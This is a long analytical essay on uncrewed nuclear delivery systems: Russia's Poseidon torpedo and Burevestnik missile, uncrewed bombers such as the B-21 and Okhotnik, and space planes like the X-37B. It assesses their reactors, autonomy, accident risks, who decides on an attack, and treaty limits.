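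Attacking aircraft carriers would demand much more of the software. Portal Obronny and Honrada both mention American carrier groups as possible targets. A carrier moving at 30 knots can travel more than 4,000 kilometres in 80 hours, so coordinates entered at launch would be useless by the time Poseidon arrived. Unless the submarine fired from much closer, Poseidon would have to find the carrier on its own and tell it apart from tankers and escorts. It would then be selecting its target, and the person who ordered the launch would know only what kind of ship it was looking for. Russian officials have not shown that Poseidon can find a carrier. They have presented it as a multipurpose weapon that could attack carriers with either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, according to a 2021 Chatham House report that Honrada summarizes.

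Honrada also repeats a suggestion from a 2022 article in the American naval journal *Proceedings* that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of Perimeter, the Soviet-built retaliation system. This is speculation about who or what would order a launch, and Poseidon's guidance is not evidence for it.

### A reactor with nobody aboard

Hwang and Kim are more concerned with the reactor than with the software. Over a long time at sea, vibration, impacts and corrosion turn small defects into large ones. The crew of a nuclear submarine inspects and repairs the reactor, but on an uncrewed vehicle a defect can worsen with nobody there to notice. If the pressure boundary (the vessel and pipes that hold in the coolant) fails, radioactive material can escape into the sea.

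On crewed submarines, sailors have been able to respond to reactor accidents. When the reactor of the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant in 1961, sailors went into the compartment and built a makeshift cooling system. They kept the reactor from overheating further, but eight of them died of radiation exposure within weeks. In 1968, an accident with the liquid-metal-cooled reactor of the Soviet submarine K-27 killed nine men, but the crew still got the boat home. Experts cited by Reuters think Poseidon's reactor may also use liquid metal. In a similar accident, a Poseidon would have only its automatic controls, and Russia might not learn of the accident or know where the wreck was.

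Hwang and Kim's second argument is that an attack would break up Poseidon's reactor and scatter its contents, because the reactor and warhead share one shell and do not separate before the target. They estimate that a small reactor producing 10 megawatts of electricity releases about as much energy in a year of operation as a 300-kiloton American W87 warhead, or about 1,300 terajoules. Splitting uranium or plutonium leaves radioactive fragments roughly in proportion to the energy released, so the two would leave comparable quantities. But the reactor also builds up elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium, some of which last for a very long time. Hwang and Kim conclude that the reactor's radioactivity would last more than 100,000 years, about 1,000 times longer than a weapon's, and that every nuclear-powered weapon is in effect a massive dirty bomb.

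This comparison depends on the reactor having run for a year. On an 80-hour voyage, it would run for less than one per cent of that time and release about 12 terajoules, or roughly three kilotons. The reactor would then add little to the immediate fallout from a two-megaton warhead. Long-lived atoms also give off radiation less often, so a longer lifetime does not by itself mean greater harm. The argument is much stronger for a Poseidon that has patrolled for months, which is also the most likely to have worn out.

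The damage from a leak in deep water may be smaller than Hwang and Kim suggest. The Soviet submarine Komsomolets sank in the Norwegian Sea in 1989 with a reactor and two nuclear torpedoes. When a Norwegian-led expedition examined the wreck in 2019, some samples from a ventilation pipe contained up to 800,000 times the normal level of radioactive caesium, but it diluted so quickly that the scientists saw no danger to people or fish. An accident in a shallow harbour or fishing ground could be much worse. Hwang and Kim want states to report such accidents under the 1986 convention on early notification, but a state could report an accident only if it knew about it.

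They also argue that Poseidon's long voyage would give defenders time to mislead it by feeding false data to its sensors and exploiting the weaknesses of pattern-matching AI. This would work only if Poseidon relies on such AI, or at least on outside signals. A vehicle that navigates mostly by measuring its own movements would be harder to mislead.

### Whether Russia needs it

Putin justifies Poseidon as a response to American missile defence. When he announced it in 2018, together with the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, he cited the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). The fear is that an American first strike could destroy most of Russia's missiles, and interceptors would then have to stop only the few that were left. A weapon that travels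 underwater avoids the interceptors. Kristensen and colleagues think the Russian leadership has long held this fear, so it is probably more than a pretext.

It is harder to show that Russia's existing missiles could not get past American defences. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of them, about 160 would remain. The United States has long had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental missiles, and would probably fire more than one at each warhead. Russian missiles can also carry decoys. Poseidon is therefore easier to justify as insurance against a future shield, such as the much larger one that President Donald Trump ordered in 2025, than as a response to existing defences.

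Poseidon is an odd safeguard against a first strike, because far fewer submarines will carry it than carry Russia's ballistic missiles. Russia has 13 ballistic-missile submarines in two fleets and two Poseidon carriers, which are due to share a base. An enemy able to track the 13 could presumably track the Poseidon carriers as well. TWZ suggests that Poseidon could be more resilient than submarine-launched missiles if an enemy tried to paralyse Russia's forces in a first strike. But it would have an advantage only if both carriers survived and missile defence stopped nearly everything else Russia launched.

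In Slovenske novice, Richard Connolly, a specialist on Russian defence at the Royal United Services Institute in London, calls Poseidon a doomsday weapon. He argues that spending billions on a defence against it would make little sense, because Russia would use it only after a general nuclear war had begun. Alberque, in the same report, accepts that Poseidon's main military purpose is retaliation but thinks that in practice Putin uses it to pressure the West. Putin announced the 2025 Poseidon test three days after a Burevestnik test was announced, during a dispute with Trump over Ukraine. This timing fits Alberque's view, although a government's reasons for publicising a weapon can differ from its reasons for developing it.

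### Haeil and China's large underwater vehicles

North Korea claims to have a weapon with a similar purpose but much lower performance. In March 2023 its state news agency announced the test of an "underwater nuclear attack drone" called Haeil, the Korean word for tsunami, which was supposed to destroy ships and ports with a radioactive wave. The agency reported that the drone had cruised for more than 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres before setting off a test warhead. It later announced that another version, Haeil-2, had covered 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours, an average of 14 km/h. That range would be enough to reach South Korean and some Japanese ports but not the United States.

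State media published photographs, and the army showed large torpedo-shaped objects in a parade that July, so some kind of vehicle probably exists. North Korea's claims about its endurance, its depth and especially its nuclear warhead are unverified. South Korea's military said in 2023 that the North was developing underwater drones but had probably exaggerated or fabricated its results. Even so, Haeil is the closest parallel to Poseidon because it has a declared nuclear role. Like Poseidon, it would be difficult to recall. It is also slow, and North Korea already has many ballistic missiles that could hit the same ports in minutes.

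China, by contrast, has declared no nuclear role for its large underwater drones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed some that outside analysts judged to be around 18 metres long, almost as long as Poseidon. Their size alone prompted some comparisons with the Russian weapon, but a large hull is also useful for carrying batteries, sensors and mines, and Saalman's 2026 survey lists only conventional tasks for such vehicles. None of the drones on display is known to have a reactor.

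The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that Chinese researchers had designed a small disposable reactor for a long-range torpedo, which would be the most direct Chinese counterpart to Poseidon. The design existed only on paper, and the researchers intended the torpedo to carry a conventional warhead. China may have undisclosed plans for a nuclear-armed underwater drone, but the public evidence for one is little more than the size of China's large underwater drones.

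## Burevestnik and uncrewed bombers

Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile that Putin announced together with Poseidon in March 2018, flies one way. A recoverable drone, or a bomber that can fly without a crew, could return with its weapon still aboard. This matters most before anyone has ordered an attack, when a government may want its weapons in the air but not yet on their way to a target.

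### A claimed flight of 14,000 kilometres

On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. TASS's *Russia’s Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile covers 8,700-mile distance* quotes him as adding that this was "not the limit".

Those figures give an average speed of about 933 km/h, roughly that of an airliner. In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026), two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated the missile's speed from disturbances in the exhaust of its booster rockets, visible in Russian video footage. Their estimate was about 0.79 times the speed of sound, which is also about 933 km/h in Arctic air at minus 5 degrees Celsius. The match is partly luck, since Gerasimov gave round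 numbers. It shows that the claimed speed is plausible for a missile of this shape, but anyone inventing a flight would also have picked a plausible speed.

Norwegian security officials later confirmed that Russia had conducted a test at Novaya Zemlya at that time. The officials said the missile flew "significantly longer than before" but gave no distance or duration, according to Hecla and Kemp. Flight-tracking data showed American WC-135 aircraft, which sample the air for radioactive particles, moving to the region. Russia released no video of the flight, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile* (2026). Nobody outside Russia has publicly confirmed that the missile flew 14,000 kilometres or that the reactor powered it all the way.

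Burevestnik's earlier test record was poor. Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020, though American intelligence considered at least two of them partial successes. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa test range on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* puts the toll at seven by including two service members. Russian officials never named the weapon involved, but the United States identified it as Burevestnik.

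Hecla and Kemp think the team was recovering a test missile when its reactor underwent a criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction. Their evidence is fairly strong. Russia's weather service reported fission products in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, then deleted the statement. The products were short-lived, so they point to a reaction that had just taken place. Doctors also told reporters that injured Rosatom workers were contaminated with caesium-137, another fission product.

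After the 2025 flight Putin said, "The decisive tests are now complete," according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. In May 2026 he said that work on both Burevestnik and Poseidon was in its final stage, TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces* reports. In August both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya. *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026), published by The Insider, quotes a Norwegian analyst as saying that this might mean Russia was preparing another test. Nilsen also reported ships in the area. There appears to have been no public report of a flight by early October. Another test would not contradict Putin, because armed forces also test missiles already in service, but there is no public evidence that Burevestnik is in service.

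### A reactor in place of a burner

A jet engine compresses incoming air, heats it by burning fuel and lets it expand through a turbine and out of the back. The turbine drives the compressor, and the escaping air pushes the aircraft forward. A nuclear jet engine works the same way but heats the air with a reactor instead of burning fuel.

Hecla and Kemp measured the missile from Russian videos, using objects of known size in the factory, such as fire extinguishers and a pallet truck. They estimated that it is about 9.5 metres long and weighs about 3.3 tonnes, and calculated that its reactor would have to produce around 4.3 megawatts of heat in level flight. Over 15 hours, that is about 65 megawatt-hours, which a reactor can supply by splitting roughly three grams of uranium, although its core must contain far more to sustain a chain reaction. Producing the same heat would take about 5.4 tonnes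 of kerosene, more than the missile weighs. Even a kerosene engine twice as efficient would need 2.7 tonnes.

Fuel would therefore not limit the missile's range, but radiation would limit its time in the air by making metal brittle, damaging electronics and breaking down lubricants. Hecla and Kemp expect the missile to last for tens to hundreds of hours. At the claimed speed, it would fly more than twice around the Earth in 100 hours, so Putin's phrase "unlimited range" is fair enough for an attack on any target, but would be misleading for a patrol lasting months.

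The lightest design sends air straight through channels in the hot core, and Hecla and Kemp consider it the most likely because the missile is so narrow. In this design, fission products can leak from the fuel into the exhaust, and neutrons escaping from the reactor make the surrounding air radioactive. They calculate that the neutrons alone create at least 5 terabecquerels of radioactivity per megawatt-hour, which would be more than 300 terabecquerels for a flight like the one Gerasimov described. Nearly all of this is argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity in less than two hours, so little would remain after a day. Monitoring stations might still detect some of the gases, which would help other governments confirm that a flight had taken place.

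The United States also explored nuclear-powered cruise missiles during the Cold War. One plan would have given the Snark, an intercontinental cruise missile, a nuclear engine to keep it flying for up to 200 hours. Another, Project Pluto, aimed to build a missile that would fly at treetop height at 3.5 times the speed of sound and drop bombs on several targets along the way. Engineers built a full-scale Pluto engine and ran it on the ground. Hecla and Kemp write that the programmes ended because Congress saw no well-defined military purpose for them, while Castanet reports that both superpowers shelved such missiles as too hazardous. These explanations are compatible, since a government will accept less danger from a weapon it doesn't need.

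Burevestnik's purpose is also unclear. A long-range missile can fly around radars and approach from an unexpected direction. But satellites could see the heat of Burevestnik's booster rockets, and Hecla and Kemp find no sign that it is harder to detect on radar than an ordinary cruise missile. It flies at subsonic speed, so defenders could shoot it down. A direct flight from northern Russia to Washington would take about eight hours, compared with half an hour for a ballistic missile. Hecla and Kemp regard Burevestnik as a hedge against better missile defences and a prestige weapon, and don't think it gives Russia a decisive advantage.

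### Launching before the decision to attack

More than seven years after announcing Burevestnik, Putin said that the armed forces still had to work out how they would use it. Liang and Karamitsu report that in September 2024 the satellite-imagery analyst Decker Eveleth identified a possible Burevestnik launch site beside a nuclear warhead store at Vologda, nearly 500 kilometres from Moscow. A fixed site next to a warhead store would be an obvious target in a first strike.

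Russia could avoid losing the missiles on the ground by launching them early in a crisis. Hecla and Kemp compare this with sending submarines to sea or moving missile trucks out of their garages, and suggest an early launch could deter an attacker. An early launch could also look like the start of an attack. They stress that all this is speculative, because almost nothing is public about how Russia would command the weapon.

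When a crisis ends, a submarine can sail home and a truck can drive back, but there is no sign that Burevestnik can land. If leaders launched one as a precaution and then decided not to attack, they would have to bring down a running reactor and a nuclear warhead somewhere. A recall signal, if the missile could receive one, would at best let them choose where. The Nyonoksa accident, which happened during a recovery from the sea, suggests that recovering the missile would also be dangerous.

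If the missile were circling while Russian leaders decided whether to attack, its computers would have custody of a warhead before the order was given, as Poseidon's would on a long patrol. Hecla and Kemp mention informal statements by people close to the Russian military that Burevestnik may be able to change its route in response to defences. This would help it survive while it waited, but would not determine who decides when it attacks.

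Even without a crisis, a government that saw a nuclear-powered missile on a test flight heading towards its cities might shoot it down to protect its people. Hecla and Kemp worry that this could lead to an escalation that neither side intended.

### The B-21, the Okhotnik and the GJ-11

The B-21 Raider, the new American stealth bomber, comes closest to combining a nuclear role with the possibility of flying without a crew. According to Bronk (2019), in the Europe and North America volume of SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the US Air Force had said it saw no place for uncrewed aircraft in nuclear missions, but it was developing the B-21 so that it could fly without a crew on future conventional ones. When the Air Force unveiled the bomber in December 2022, a spokeswoman said that the design allowed for uncrewed flight but that the service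 had not decided to use the option.

American officials have therefore kept the two capabilities apart, in line with General Rand's preference for a man in the loop. A later government could change this policy. Much of the software that could fly a B-21 on a conventional raid would also work on a nuclear one, but engineers would still need another way to do the crew's weapon-related tasks, such as checking that an order is authentic and unlocking the bomb.

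Russia's S-70 Okhotnik is a large, stealthy flying-wing drone that first flew in August 2019. Russia has presented it mainly as a companion for the Su-57 fighter and has not announced a nuclear role for it. The uncrewed nuclear bomber that a Russian general predicted in 2012 was a separate idea for the 2040s. Bronk thought in 2019 that industrial limitations were holding back Russia's work on stealthy, highly automated aircraft.

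China showed the GJ-11, a smaller stealthy drone, at a parade in October 2019. Bronk calls it Sharp Sword, the prototype's name. Saalman's 2026 survey reports no nuclear weapon or nuclear mission for it. Payload capacity alone can't show whether a drone has a nuclear role, because modern nuclear bombs are small. Versions of the American B61 weigh roughly 300 to 550 kilograms, so a drone that can carry an ordinary half-tonne bomb could lift at least some of them.

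No state is publicly known to field a recoverable drone armed with a nuclear weapon. A state could have one in secret, but a government that wanted it as a deterrent would have reason to disclose it, as Russia did with Poseidon and Burevestnik.

### Why a combat drone has to act by itself

Bronk first discusses drones that air forces already use in large numbers, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper. Crews on the ground fly them through satellite links, which are easy to disrupt. A communications satellite in high orbit is about 36,000 kilometres away, while an enemy jammer might be 36 kilometres away. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so at equal power the jammer's signal would be about a million times stronger when it reached the drone. Antennas that receive signals only from the satellite's direction remove part of this advantage. A drone can also lose contact by turning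 sharply, which it needs to do to evade a missile.

An aircraft meant to fight a well-armed enemy therefore can't depend on remote control. Bronk argues that it must be able to find, identify, rank and attack targets under rules set before take-off. This need is even greater in a nuclear conflict, because he expects attacks on satellites early in the exchange. He concludes that uncrewed combat aircraft have to be lethal autonomous weapons "almost by logical necessity". Their designers can still require a human to approve each attack whenever a link is available.

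None of this takes very advanced software. In 2005, American X-45 prototypes pooled their sensor data, found air-defence threats and attacked them as a group under preprogrammed rules. Bronk thinks a radar switched on in a major war is a fairly simple target, because attacking it requires few subtle judgements about civilians.

His argument fits a nuclear mission less well than it may seem. A drone that hunts mobile radars has to choose its own targets, but a nuclear drone could carry a list of fixed targets that people had picked in advance. It would need autonomy to navigate and evade defences over a long patrol, but neither task involves deciding to use the weapon. It would still need an order to attack, which would have to come through the links that Bronk expects an enemy to break.

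Under a Cold War procedure called positive control, American bombers flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a valid order to continue. A drone could follow the same rule. An enemy could then send it home by jamming the link, but a state with other nuclear weapons could accept that. Under the opposite rule, a drone would attack if it lost contact, so a broken antenna could start a nuclear war.

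Bronk favours keeping pilots for nuclear missions. He points out that human understanding of the wider situation has averted nuclear war more than once, and that billions of lives could depend on a decision made in seconds. His argument is strongest for judgements made aboard the aircraft, such as whether an order makes sense. If a president on the ground makes the decision, a pilot is only one more person who might notice a mistake.

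### Patrolling with a warhead aboard

A nuclear drone would be most attractive for getting weapons off their bases, because bombers on the ground are easy to destroy. In the 1960s the United States kept some bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard, but such patrols exhaust crews and need many aircraft. Bronk gives an example from conventional forces of how crews increase the number of aircraft needed. Of about 145 British Typhoon fighters, only around 55 were generally available for front-line use, partly because pilots needed the others for training. Drones would not need training flights to keep pilots in practice, so a smaller fleet could keep the same number on patrol. If a crisis passed, the drones could return to base, which Burevestnik can't do.

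The accidents on those bomber patrols are also the best evidence against repeating them. In January 1966 an American B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the navy needed about 80 days to recover another from the sea. In January 1968 a second B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland with four bombs aboard, and the United States ended the patrols. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. Removing the crews would have saved lives but would not have prevented the plutonium contamination. A drone would also have to refuel in flight to stay up for days, and that was the manoeuvre that went wrong at Palomares.

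Removing the crew may even make accidents more likely, because commanders can send drones into danger without planning a rescue. Bronk counts this as an advantage, which makes sense for a drone with conventional bombs. But commanders should be at least as careful with a nuclear-armed drone as with a crewed bomber, because losing the weapon matters more than losing the aircraft.

Uncrewed aircraft have gone astray since at least the 1950s. In December 1956, a Snark without a warhead stopped responding to its controllers during a test flight from Florida, failed to self-destruct on command and disappeared towards Brazil, where a farmer found the wreckage in the 1980s. In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down an Okhotnik over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it. The wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held territory, and Ukrainian investigators reportedly found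 the remains of a glide bomb. If the Okhotnik had been carrying a nuclear weapon, Russia would have had to choose between shooting down its own warhead and letting it fly on towards the enemy.

People still dispute how Iran obtained an American RQ-170 drone in 2011. Bronk writes that Iran overrode the command link, which is close to Iran's own account, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Both explanations suggest that an enemy could obtain a warhead from a nuclear-armed drone, either by taking control of the aircraft or because it malfunctioned. Electronic locks could stop the captors from detonating the weapon, but not from studying its design or removing the plutonium or uranium.

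An adversary would also have to guess what the drone was doing, because a bomber on patrol and a bomber on its way to attack look the same on radar until one turns back. Governments could reduce the danger by flying drones along known routes far from borders, but this would make them easier to find and shoot down. A stealthy drone is harder to find, but it can't signal resolve while it is undetected, and it would cause the most alarm if radar picked it up close to its target.

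Bronk asks whether the other side would be more willing to shoot down an uncrewed aircraft, and whether doing so would lead to less escalation because nobody would die. Both may be true of an unarmed drone. If the drone carries nuclear weapons, however, a greater willingness to shoot makes escalation more likely, because the attacker might believe it was destroying a cheap machine while the owner saw an attack on its nuclear forces. Serim similarly warns in *Drone technology and the future of nuclear weapons* that adding autonomous drones to nuclear arsenals could blur the line between conventional and nuclear threats.

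Serim is more optimistic about drones' value for deterrence, arguing that they could help nuclear forces get through air defences, provide better information about targets and make arsenals more likely to survive an attack. But most of these benefits don't require a drone to carry a nuclear weapon. Unarmed drones can jam radars, act as decoys and watch for incoming threats while missiles or crewed bombers carry the warheads. This avoids risking a warhead in a drone crash, which weakens the case for putting nuclear weapons on drones.

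Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept the most risk if they fear losing their whole arsenal on the ground and have no missile submarines or large bomber force to fall back on. But these states are also likely to have the fewest tanker aircraft, military satellites and distant airfields. Without those, a drone could not stay up for days or reliably receive the order to attack or return. Moving missiles between hiding places by truck would give these states much of the protection that drones would, and the warheads would stay with people who could guard them.

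## Space planes and weapons in orbit

A space plane, the third kind of vehicle in the 2019 forecast, can stay in orbit for years, while no drone has stayed in the air for more than a few months. It is launched on an ordinary rocket. To return, it fires a thruster to slow down, re-enters the atmosphere and glides to a runway. Only the United States and China now fly space planes in orbit, both without a crew.

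The American space plane is the X-37B, which began as a NASA project in 1999 and passed to the Air Force in 2006. Centrum.cz's *Po 908 dnech ve vesmíru přistál sám* lists it as 8.8 metres long and about five tonnes, with a payload bay of 2.1 by 1.2 metres, roughly the size of a pickup truck bed. Boeing has built two. A Space Force squadron operates the craft from the ground day to day, according to Ayre (2026) in *X-37B Program Selected for Aviation Week Laureates Award in Space Category*. The craft lands by itself, but this does not require modern AI, since the Soviet shuttle Buran also landed automatically in 1988.

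### Twelve missions

Secure World Foundation's *X-37B Orbital Test Vehicle* (2024), a fact sheet from an American organisation that studies space security, lists the first seven flights of the American space plane. China publishes much less about its craft, and most of what outsiders know comes from tracking data.

| Mission | Launch | Time in orbit | Known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-37B, missions 1 to 4 | 2010 to 2015 | 224 to 718 days | Technology tests, changes of altitude |
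| X-37B, mission 5 | September 2017 | 780 days | Released three small satellites |
| X-37B, mission 6 | May 2020 | 908 days | Released a satellite built by cadets, tested beaming power by microwave |
| X-37B, mission 7 | December 2023 | 434 days | Flew as high as 38,838 km, used the atmosphere to change orbit |
| X-37B, mission 8 | August 2025 | Still in orbit in April 2026 | Laser communications, navigation without GPS |
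| China, mission 1 | September 2020 | 2 days | Released a small satellite |
| China, mission 2 | August 2022 | 276 days | Raised its orbit, manoeuvred near an object it had released |
| China, mission 3 | December 2023 | 268 days | Released a small satellite |
| China, mission 4 | February 2026 | Still in orbit on 27 October 2026 | Released an object and rejoined it |

Officially, the United States uses the X-37B to test reusable spacecraft and carry experiments. The eighth mission carries a quantum sensor for finding the craft's position when GPS is unavailable, according to Airforce Technology's *USSF’s X-37B launches on eighth mission aboard Falcon 9*. Boeing's *X-37B keeps pushing the edge of on-orbit testing* (2026) reports that the mission had lasted more than 230 days as of April 2026, and no landing appears to have been announced since.

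The most unusual manoeuvre took place on the seventh mission, and the Space Force disclosed it in advance (Albon, 2024, *Secret X-37B spaceplane maneuvers could impact future space operations*). The craft was in a long, narrow orbit. At the low point of each circuit it dipped into the thin upper atmosphere, where drag slowed it slightly and so lowered the high point of the next circuit. Using drag this way saves fuel. In 2019 Heather Wilson, a former Air Force secretary, had suggested that the X-37B could use such dips to change orbit unpredictably, though amateur trackers had seen no sign of it at the time.

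China describes its craft as a step towards cheaper travel to and from orbit for peaceful purposes. On its second mission, the craft climbed from an orbit of 346 by 593 km to one of 593 by 608 km, according to China in Space's *What Do We Know About China's Reusable Spaceplane?*. The astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell found that, on its fourth mission, the craft released a smaller object in June 2026 and the two came back together in July, with similar activity in August and September (reported in IBTimes UK's *US Intelligence Reveals Clearest Image Yet of China's Top-Secret Spaceplane Resembling X-37B*). A craft that can do this might be able to repair, refuel or seize a satellite. Samson and Kunasek (2026) note in *Chinese Reusable Experimental Spacecraft Fact Sheet* that the craft has never approached a non-Chinese object.

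### The Russian suspicion

At the Seoul event in 2020, Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, voiced a Russian suspicion about the X-37B. He complained that little about it was public and argued that a Pentagon project must have a military purpose. He thought partial information suggested that within five years it could carry lasers able to counter ballistic missiles. Asia Times misnamed the craft the X-38B in its report.

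This fear concerns missile defence rather than nuclear delivery. Lasers that could shoot down Russian missiles would weaken Russia's second-strike capability, while one more American warhead would change little. In his own chapter of Saalman's volume, Kozyulin writes only that the X-37B and two other American projects will change confrontation in space.

The five years ended in early 2025 without any public sign of such a laser, and the X-37B would be poorly suited to carry one. The laser that shot down a ballistic missile in a 2010 American test took up much of the fuselage of a Boeing 747. The X-37B has only as much cargo space as a pickup truck and gets its electricity from solar panels.

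Kozyulin's argument about secrecy is stronger. Before the X-37B's fifth mission, the Air Force said the spacecraft would deploy small satellites, but it never announced when they were released. The American military left the three satellites out of its public catalogue until they had fallen from orbit, and the United States registered them with the United Nations only in 2020. The Secure World Foundation accepts that this secrecy could hide an intelligence programme or tests of offensive technology.

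In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed that the United States had fielded "on-orbit space control weapons", which gave such suspicions more weight. WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reports that he did not describe the weapons or say what they could attack. He also did not name the X-37B, and nothing public connects it with the weapons.

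The X-37B's observed behaviour suggests that it is not a weapon. It has never come close to any other known object in space, apart from those it released, and it usually flies at 285 to 400 km, well below most working satellites. Russian sources claim that in October 2021 it released a small object that stayed about 200 metres away for a day. But TRT World's *US military drone returns to Earth after 908 days in space* dates the release of FalconSat-8, the cadets' satellite, to the same month, so the Russians may have seen that. Brett (2026), in *X-37B Orbital Test Vehicle Fact Sheet*, still finds little evidence that the craft is a weapon.

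### Hitting a target from orbit

A space plane in low orbit can't stay above its target. At 400 km it moves at about 7.7 kilometres a second and circles the Earth in about 92 minutes. The Earth turns about 23 degrees in that time, so each pass crosses the equator roughly 2,600 km west of the previous one. A given city passes under the orbit only about twice a day, and even then the craft may be on the other side of the world.

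A space plane passes no further north than the latitude equal to its orbit's tilt from the equator. The X-37B typically uses tilts between 38 and 54.5 degrees. At the lowest, it would never pass over Russia, which lies entirely north of 41 degrees. The highest would take it to about 140 km south of Moscow.

A government could get around this by using more craft. Suppose each one carried a weapon that could steer 1,000 km to either side of its path. The equator is about 40,000 km long and every orbit crosses it twice, so ten evenly spaced orbits would cover it. With three craft in each orbit, one would pass within reach of a given target about every half hour. The government would need to keep 30 craft in orbit, while a single missile in a silo can strike the target at any time. Space-based missile defence has the same problem, which helps to explain its cost. The United States plans to put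 interceptors in orbit, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based parts of the scheme could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years.

The weapon must also brake to leave orbit. If the X-37B released a bomb, the bomb would keep circling beside it at the same speed. Slowing the bomb by about 100 metres a second would bring it down some 40 minutes later, almost half a world away. Slowing it by a kilometre a second would cut the descent to about ten minutes, but with a typical rocket engine the fuel would make up more than a quarter of the weapon's starting mass.

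Secure World Foundation concludes that the X-37B has "near-zero feasibility" as a weapon against targets on the ground. The payload bay has little room for a weapon with a braking rocket, and if the craft itself dived at the target, it would be a slow glider that air defences could easily shoot down. The lack of room is a stronger objection to projectiles that do damage only by their speed, which have to be heavy, than to a nuclear warhead. The cone that carries the American W87 warhead is about 1.75 metres long and 55 centimetres wide, so one might fit in the bay with a small rocket attached.

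An orbital warhead is therefore probably possible, and its one advantage over a missile would be surprise. If the craft was already in position, the victim might have ten minutes' warning instead of thirty, and the warhead could come from a direction that the victim's radars did not cover. A government planning a surprise attack could wait until the craft was in the right place, but a government retaliating after an attack would have to use whatever was overhead. Orbit therefore suits a first strike much better than the second strike that the forecast's reasoning depends on.

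### Fractional orbits

The Soviet Union avoided the wait by keeping its orbital weapon on the ground until someone ordered an attack. Its fractional orbital bombardment system, in service from the late 1960s until 1983, was a missile that put a warhead into low orbit and then braked it before it completed one circuit. The warhead could fly over the South Pole and reach the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north. That route is about 30,000 km long and would have taken more than an hour, twice the flight time of the direct route. The missile also had to carry a smaller warhead, because reaching orbit and braking both use fuel.

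This advantage lasted only until the early 1970s, when American satellites became able to detect the heat of a launch regardless of the missile's later path. The 1979 SALT II arms control agreement banned such systems. It never formally came into force, but the Soviet Union still dismantled its systems.

China's 2021 test combined this idea with a glide vehicle, which is harder to predict because it can steer away from its orbital path as it descends. After the *Financial Times* reported the test, the Chinese foreign ministry said it had been a routine trial of reusable spacecraft technology. As far as anyone outside China knows, the test and China's space plane belong to different programmes, but the ministry's reply shows how easily a government can describe one as the other.

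In both systems, as with an ordinary missile, a person orders the attack before the warhead leaves the ground. A space plane with a warhead aboard would orbit the Earth for months before anyone ordered an attack.

### A warhead for use against satellites

American officials do accuse Russia of planning to keep a nuclear weapon in orbit, but on a satellite and for a different use. The Biden administration made the allegation in 2024. In October 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Russia was developing a satellite designed to carry a nuclear weapon, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). The agency warned that an explosion could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites. The blog Law in Action says Cosmos-2553, launched in February 2022, is a satellite for testing components of the weapon. The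 evidence is secret, so outsiders can't check the claim. Putin said in 2024 that Russia opposed putting nuclear weapons in space.

A nuclear explosion in space does its damage through radiation, because there is no air to carry a blast wave. X-rays immediately hit satellites in its line of sight, and electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field wear down the electronics of others over weeks or months. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 km above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, and put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

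Such a weapon avoids most of the difficulties of bombing the ground from orbit. It does not have to brake, survive re-entry or pass over a particular city, and a large explosion does not need precise aim. It would also damage the satellites of Russia and its partners, which gives Russia a good reason not to use it except in desperation.

Like an armed space plane, the satellite would carry a warhead before anyone had decided to use it. Radio reaches a satellite far more easily than it reaches Poseidon, so Russian commanders on the ground could keep control of that decision. They would still have to decide in advance what the satellite would do if an enemy jammed or destroyed its links. No public evidence shows what Russia intends.

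### What Article IV bans

The United States, Russia and China have all joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. In Article IV, parties promise not to place "any objects carrying nuclear weapons" or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install such weapons on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way.

An X-37B carrying a nuclear warhead would violate the Outer Space Treaty as soon as it reached orbit. A ballistic missile does not violate the treaty because it only passes through space. The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system was a less clear case, but in 1967 the American government took the view that a warhead that came down before completing a circuit was not in orbit under the treaty. Article IV does not forbid developing an orbital nuclear weapon, so Russia would violate it only by putting one in orbit. Detonating one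 in space would violate the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests there.

Conventional weapons in orbit are legal under the Outer Space Treaty. WYSO reports that the treaty reserves outer space for peaceful purposes, but Article IV applies that rule only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. The weapons Meink announced are therefore legal unless they are nuclear, chemical or biological.

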